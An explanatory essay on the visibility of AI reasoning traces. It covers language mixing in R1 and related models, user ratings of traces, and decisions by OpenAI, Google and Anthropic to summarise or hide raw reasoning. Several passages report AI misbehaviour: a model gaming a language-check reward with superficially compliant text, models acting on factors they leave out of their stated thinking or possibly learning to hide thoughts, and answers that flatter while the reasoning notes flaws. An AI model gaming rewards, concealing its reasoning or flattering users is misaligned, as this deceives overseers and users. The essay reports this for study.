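Readers can't follow a trace in a language they don't know, so the obvious remedy is to force the model to use their language. Li and colleagues tried this on a preview version of QwQ by blocking all English words when the question was in Chinese. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But on problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, QwQ did better when restricted to Chinese, probably because it had seen most such problems in Chinese during training.

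Wang and colleagues controlled the script in which three models distilled from R1 reasoned about logic puzzles. Accuracy fell little on English, French and Chinese questions when the models kept to the language's usual script. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the native script gave the worst results. Forcing the models to reason about Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44 to 115 per cent compared with leaving the script unrestricted.

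Models may also abandon the requested language when problems get harder. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model to reason in the language of the question. In Bengali, its compliance fell from 97.9 per cent on the easiest problems to 1.6 per cent at the next level, yet accuracy rose from 47.5 to 50.9 per cent. In Swahili, compliance fell similarly and accuracy rose from 4.5 to 35.7 per cent. The two levels contain different problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language, but a gain as large as the one in Swahili is hard to explain otherwise when the problems are harder.

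The effect on accuracy also depends on how the reasoning language is enforced. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a reward for matching the question's language lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. Starting the trace with a word such as "D'accord" for French lowered accuracy only slightly and almost always kept the model in the right language, except in Swahili. *ExpLang* (2026) reports that a model trained to choose among reasoning languages almost always used the one it was told to use, and outperformed the models it was compared with. For Korean, *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that reasoning mostly in English, with key terms left in Korean, beat reasoning in either language alone.

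Rewards of this kind can also produce text that only looks compliant. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model whose reward included a yes-or-no language check. The model learned to insert enough of the target language to pass, but its reasoning was of poor quality and still full of Chinese and English words.

### How readers rated R1's traces

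People who had not sought out R1's traces found them hard to read, even in a single language. For *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people online and split them into four groups of 25. Each group read one type of trace for the same five questions about the timing of events: R1's raw traces, summaries of them, explanations another model wrote afterwards, or short correct traces a program had assembled from the relevant facts.

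| Type of trace | Could follow each step (out of 5) | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's raw trace | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Later explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program's trace | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

R1's traces also came last on every other measure of how understandable they were. Each question needed only one or two facts, and overthinking is most annoying on questions like that, so the gap might be smaller for problems that need several pages of reasoning. Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on the different types of trace, R1's raw traces gave the best results for three of them.

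### Whether the mess was a sign of authenticity

Some users liked the messy reasoning. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, reported that users saw a trace full of self-doubt followed by an overconfident answer, and that the trace "appears more honest" and builds trust. Users probably reasoned that a company faking a thought process would be unlikely to write one that repeatedly checks the same sum and switches into Chinese. R1-Zero gives this argument some support, because it began writing "wait" even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

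Wang and colleagues also decoded the intermediate layers of one distilled model as it worked on Hindi questions, and found that Latin script dominated until the last few layers. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in the decoded layers and in the trace. The mixing thus seems to reflect something about how the model processes the question, which forcing the trace into Hindi would conceal.

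Users saw R1 mix languages and ramble even though DeepSeek had cleaned the examples used to train it. DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's traces for repetition and mixed languages, and used another model to translate the reasoning into the language of the question. When it later collected about 600,000 more reasoning examples, it removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

Some of the hesitation in R1's reasoning was also present in its training examples. DeepSeek wanted its cold-start traces to include reflection and verification, and Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's human-like patterns may owe a lot to such curation. One published training example asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". Its trace begins "Okay, I need to help the user" and soon includes a "Hmm" about the twist the ending suggests. DeepSeek had prompted its ordinary chat model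 to write traces for some tasks of this kind, so a "Hmm" in R1's reasoning may imitate hesitation that DeepSeek had requested.

The stray Chinese is better evidence that nobody edited the trace after R1 wrote it, because DeepSeek had filtered such text out of the training examples and rewarded R1 for avoiding it. But an unedited trace may still misrepresent how R1 reached its answer.

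## How other AI companies changed what they show

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model much cheaper than o1 and the first available to free ChatGPT users. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *o3-mini Early Days*, they promised to show "a much more helpful and detailed" version of the reasoning soon, and credited R1 with changing their view. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), a repost of TechCrunch's report on the session, also reports Altman saying that DeepSeek had pushed the company towards revealing more.

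Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was more guarded. He said the company had not decided whether to show everything, because "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". But he knew that people, "at least power users", wanted it, and said OpenAI would look for a balance. R1 had strengthened both considerations, because it had shown how much people enjoyed reading a trace, and OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of possibly taking its intellectual property.

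### OpenAI's longer summary

On 6 February, OpenAI began showing free and paying users a fuller summary of o3-mini's reasoning, while keeping the raw trace hidden. OpenAI told TechCrunch that, in an extra step, the model reviewed the raw trace, removed any unsafe content and simplified complex ideas. The same step let people who don't use English read the result in their own language.

DeepSeek shaped the style of R1's reasoning in training and then showed users each trace unedited, while OpenAI, which had ruled out such training for o1, showed users an edited copy. OpenAI's raw traces may have been more candid than DeepSeek's, but its users couldn't check. DeepSeek also tried to train R1 not to mix languages, whereas OpenAI could let a model reason in any mixture of languages and translate the version users read. Translation would make users less likely to notice behavior such as o1's reasoning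 in Chinese, which had puzzled some people in January.

Some users immediately objected that o3-mini's new display was only a summary of its reasoning. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* collected their posts on X. One asked for the full chain of thought, "not just summarised version", another called the change disappointing for the same reason, and several accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek. TechRadar's writer, who had criticised o3-mini days earlier for showing so little, called the new display a big step forward. Another user found the trace "more endearing and funny than the stiff response", which is very close to what people had been saying about R1, so evidently a summary could have this charm too.

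Ben Dickson, who had used R1's trace to find out why his portfolio calculation failed, gave o3-mini much the same task for TechTalks. The new display let him follow how the model decided which companies counted, which entries in the price file to ignore, and how to find each share's price at the start of the month. He called it very helpful and judged that OpenAI had almost caught up on transparency. But o3-mini gave him a detailed answer and he reported no error that he had to trace, so the test didn't show whether a summary would preserve a detail, such as a share split, that explained a wrong answer.

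OpenAI's explanation for withholding the raw trace also shifted. Weil had mentioned copying on 31 January. A week later, the company told TechRadar that the raw trace "remains hidden as it's hard to understand", in a statement that did not mention rivals. Both reasons may be sincere, but they support different policies. If difficulty were the only problem, OpenAI could have added a button that showed the raw trace to anyone who wanted to try reading it.

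The claim that R1 changed what OpenAI showed is well supported, since OpenAI's own leaders made it and the change followed within a week. However, Mowshowitz pointed out that o3-mini already showed much more than o1 on the day o3-mini was released, before anyone at OpenAI had promised a change. OpenAI had also known for months that people liked to watch a model reason. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote on 6 February that when the company briefed people before o1's preview, seeing the trace live was usually their "aha" moment. R1 gave the company a stronger reason to show the reasoning, because people could now see a model's reasoning elsewhere for free.

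R1 was also cheap, and OpenAI competed on price at the same time. Dickson reported that o3-mini cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1 and $7 to $8 for R1 from American providers. Mowshowitz still found R1's reasoning trace informative that week, but wrote that he almost never wanted to ask only R1.

### Google showed more to some users and less to others

Google began showing the full reasoning of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024, a month before R1's release, so that release can't have prompted the decision. DeepSeek's preview of R1 had been online since November, however, and may have played some part. Google added the model to the Gemini app, where ordinary users could read its reasoning, on 5 February 2025 (the date given in Mezha.Media's *Google launches new versions of Gemini including a thinking model*, 2025).

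Google said the display let people see why the model had responded as it did and what it had assumed. It did not mention DeepSeek, but some journalists made the connection. *Google Adds Gemini Flash Thinking to Search, Maps and More* (Parisi, 2025) described a flurry of activity at Google "following the recent collection of Chinese AI releases". R1's app had just topped the download charts, and Google may well have hurried its own model into an app in response, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

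At about the same time, Google also stopped sending Gemini's reasoning to developers who build the model into their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model still reasoned as before. In *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that the reasoning had stopped arriving that morning. Another ran 100 queries and received no reasoning from any of them. A Google employee saw the same thing, noted that the documentation did not guarantee that thoughts would be returned, and promised to ask the internal team. Google later replied in the thread that the team had decided to show thoughts only in Google AI Studio, the company's website for trying out its models.

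The model's name included the date 21 January, and the last reply in the thread came on 11 February, so Google made this decision in the three weeks when enthusiasm for R1 was at its height. The timing suggests that R1's popularity did not simply push companies towards openness. A better explanation is that Google was treating app users and developers differently. A person reading in an app sees one trace at a time, while a developer with an API can collect the thousands of traces a rival would need for distillation. The employee gave no reason, so this is a guess.

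In May 2025, at its annual developer conference, Google replaced the raw trace in AI Studio with a summary and presented the change as an improvement. Google's *Gemini 2.5* said the summaries would organise the model's raw thoughts into a clear format with headers, key details and a record of actions such as tool use. Developers using the API, who had previously seen none of the model's reasoning, gained access to summaries, but those using AI Studio lost access to the raw trace.

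Their complaints, in the forum thread *Massive Regression*, give the most detailed account of how people had used raw traces. Many had used them to find where a model first misread an instruction, so they could correct the prompt. One wanted to know when thousands of tokens of reasoning had stopped making progress and could be cleared from the conversation. Another had learned about their own program by reading the trace as it appeared, and said this had made them feel like an engineer again and not "a LLM slot machine addict". One developer complained that customers could no longer verify how many tokens they were billed for, and another wrote that R1 was now more valuable to them than Gemini.

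Two developers described getting honest feedback from Gemini's reasoning, which, unlike its answers, did not tend to flatter. The reasoning would include flaws in their work that the answer omitted, or a conclusion that the user was clearly wrong, followed by a decision to be polite. The summaries left this out. A developer can check whether a flaw is real even if the trace is unfaithful, as Dickson could when R1's trace showed that prices were missing. But a trace is likely to be this blunt only if nobody has trained it to be agreeable.

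Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in the same thread that developers had a good case and that Google could explore bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio. He defended the change for the Gemini app, saying that very few of its users read the thoughts, but gave no figure. If he was right, most people who saw a reasoning trace in 2025 ignored it, and the praise for R1 came from an unusually attentive minority. Forum posts can't show whether he was right, because people who don't read traces have no reason to complain when they disappear.

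### Anthropic's three months of raw thinking

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 with a mode called extended thinking, and decided to show the thinking "in raw form". Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons. First, seeing the thinking makes the model's answers easier to understand and check. Second, researchers had already looked for deception by checking for contradictions between a model's thinking and its answers. Third, the thinking is often fascinating to read, and Anthropic's mathematicians and physicists found it eerily similar to their own.

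Anthropic warned in the post that the thinking would sound more detached than Claude's usual replies, because the company had left it out of the training that gives Claude its character. It wanted the model to be free to think whatever was needed, including things that were wrong or half-baked. DeepSeek had made the opposite choice with R1. Anthropic also said that its models very often make decisions based on factors they don't mention in their thinking, so reading it couldn't support a strong argument that the models were safe.

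Anthropic also had security worries. People might study the visible thinking to find better ways around Claude's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that its thoughts would be displayed might start to hide some of them. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models. It showed the raw trace except in rare cases where the thinking touched on subjects such as dangerous weapons, when it encrypted the relevant part and told the user that the rest was unavailable.

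Anthropic did not name DeepSeek in the post. The company may still have had R1 in mind five weeks after its release, but the evidence is weaker than for OpenAI, which reversed an existing policy and said why. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model with extended thinking, so there was no earlier display to compare it with, and the reasons in the post draw on the company's own research.

Anthropic's preview lasted until its next generation of models, released on 22 May 2025. In the announcement, *Claude 4*, the company said that a smaller model would now condense lengthy thought processes. It said this would be necessary only about 5 per cent of the time, since most were short enough to show in full. Customers who needed the raw text could ask the sales department for a "Developer Mode".

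The five per cent of traces that Anthropic summarised matter because they were the longest, and a model tends to write long traces when a problem is hard or its reasoning has gone wrong. R1's wrong traces were longer on average than its correct ones. If the same was true of Claude's, Anthropic was summarising the traces that a reader looking for mistakes would most want to see in full.

Anthropic gave different reasons for the change in different places. It told Axios that the change would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models". In its documentation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*, it described the purpose as "preventing misuse". Wiggers (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* that, in a draft of the announcement, Anthropic said it was not showing everything partly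 to protect its "competitive advantages". Willison was also frustrated that customers paid for the full thinking even when they received the summary.

### Whether the reasons justify hiding the raw trace

All three companies cited readability, with some justification. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, Subbarao Kambhampati said that most users can make nothing of the volumes of text these models produce, and that R1 had written "30 pages of pseudo-English" on a simple planning problem. He suggested, cynically by his own account, that OpenAI may have originally hidden its traces because it realised people would notice how incoherent they were. In his own study, the readers who rated R1's traces found summaries far easier to follow. This is a reason to offer a summary, but not to withhold the original from people who ask for it,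 such as the developers on Google's forum.

Kambhampati also had a reservation about summaries. A teacher who solves a new problem after many false starts may explain the solution in whatever way helps the students, and the explanation can be excellent without describing how the teacher found it. Similarly, a summarised trace can explain an answer well without describing how the model reached it, and this problem is in addition to any unfaithfulness in the raw trace.

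Safety is a better reason for withholding some of the text. A trace can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, and a company that shows everything will sometimes publish it. Anthropic first dealt with this by encrypting the dangerous part and saying so. Readers could still see the rest and knew that something was missing, whereas a smooth summary may give no sign of what it left out. Encryption does less to stop people from studying harmless-looking reasoning to find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic listed that risk in February but did not say how often it had happened.

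The risk of copying probably explains the companies' behaviour best. A rival can distil a reasoning model by sending it many problems and training another model on the traces and answers it returns. Raw traces give that second model worked examples rather than only final answers. DeepSeek had invited everyone to do this with R1. The risk of copying also explains why Google closed its API before it changed AI Studio, and why Anthropic would discuss raw access with customers it could identify but would not give it to everyone.

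Kambhampati considers raw traces valuable for distillation, but he also points to experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers learned to solve problems just as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces. These views are compatible if a model can learn from a trace even when its steps are unsound. In that case, a company may have a good commercial reason to guard its model's traces even if they are a poor guide to how the model works.

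It is uncertain how well hiding reasoning traces protects a company from competitors. OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from the start, yet DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well about four months after o1's preview. Once R1's traces were freely available for training, anyone who wanted raw reasoning could get it from R1 instead of o1. Hiding traces now protects only what rivals couldn't learn from freely available ones. That protection may be very valuable to a company with the strongest model but is much less valuable to one that is behind, which helps explain why DeepSeek was willing to share its traces.

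Google has since moved further from showing raw reasoning. According to its developer documentation, *Gemini thinking*, whose examples use the later model gemini-3.8-flash, the API returns only the final output by default, and developers who want more can turn on a summary. Kilpatrick had predicted in 2025 that the trend would eventually reverse. He could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more within their reasoning, such as using tools, because people would need to trace what the system had done.
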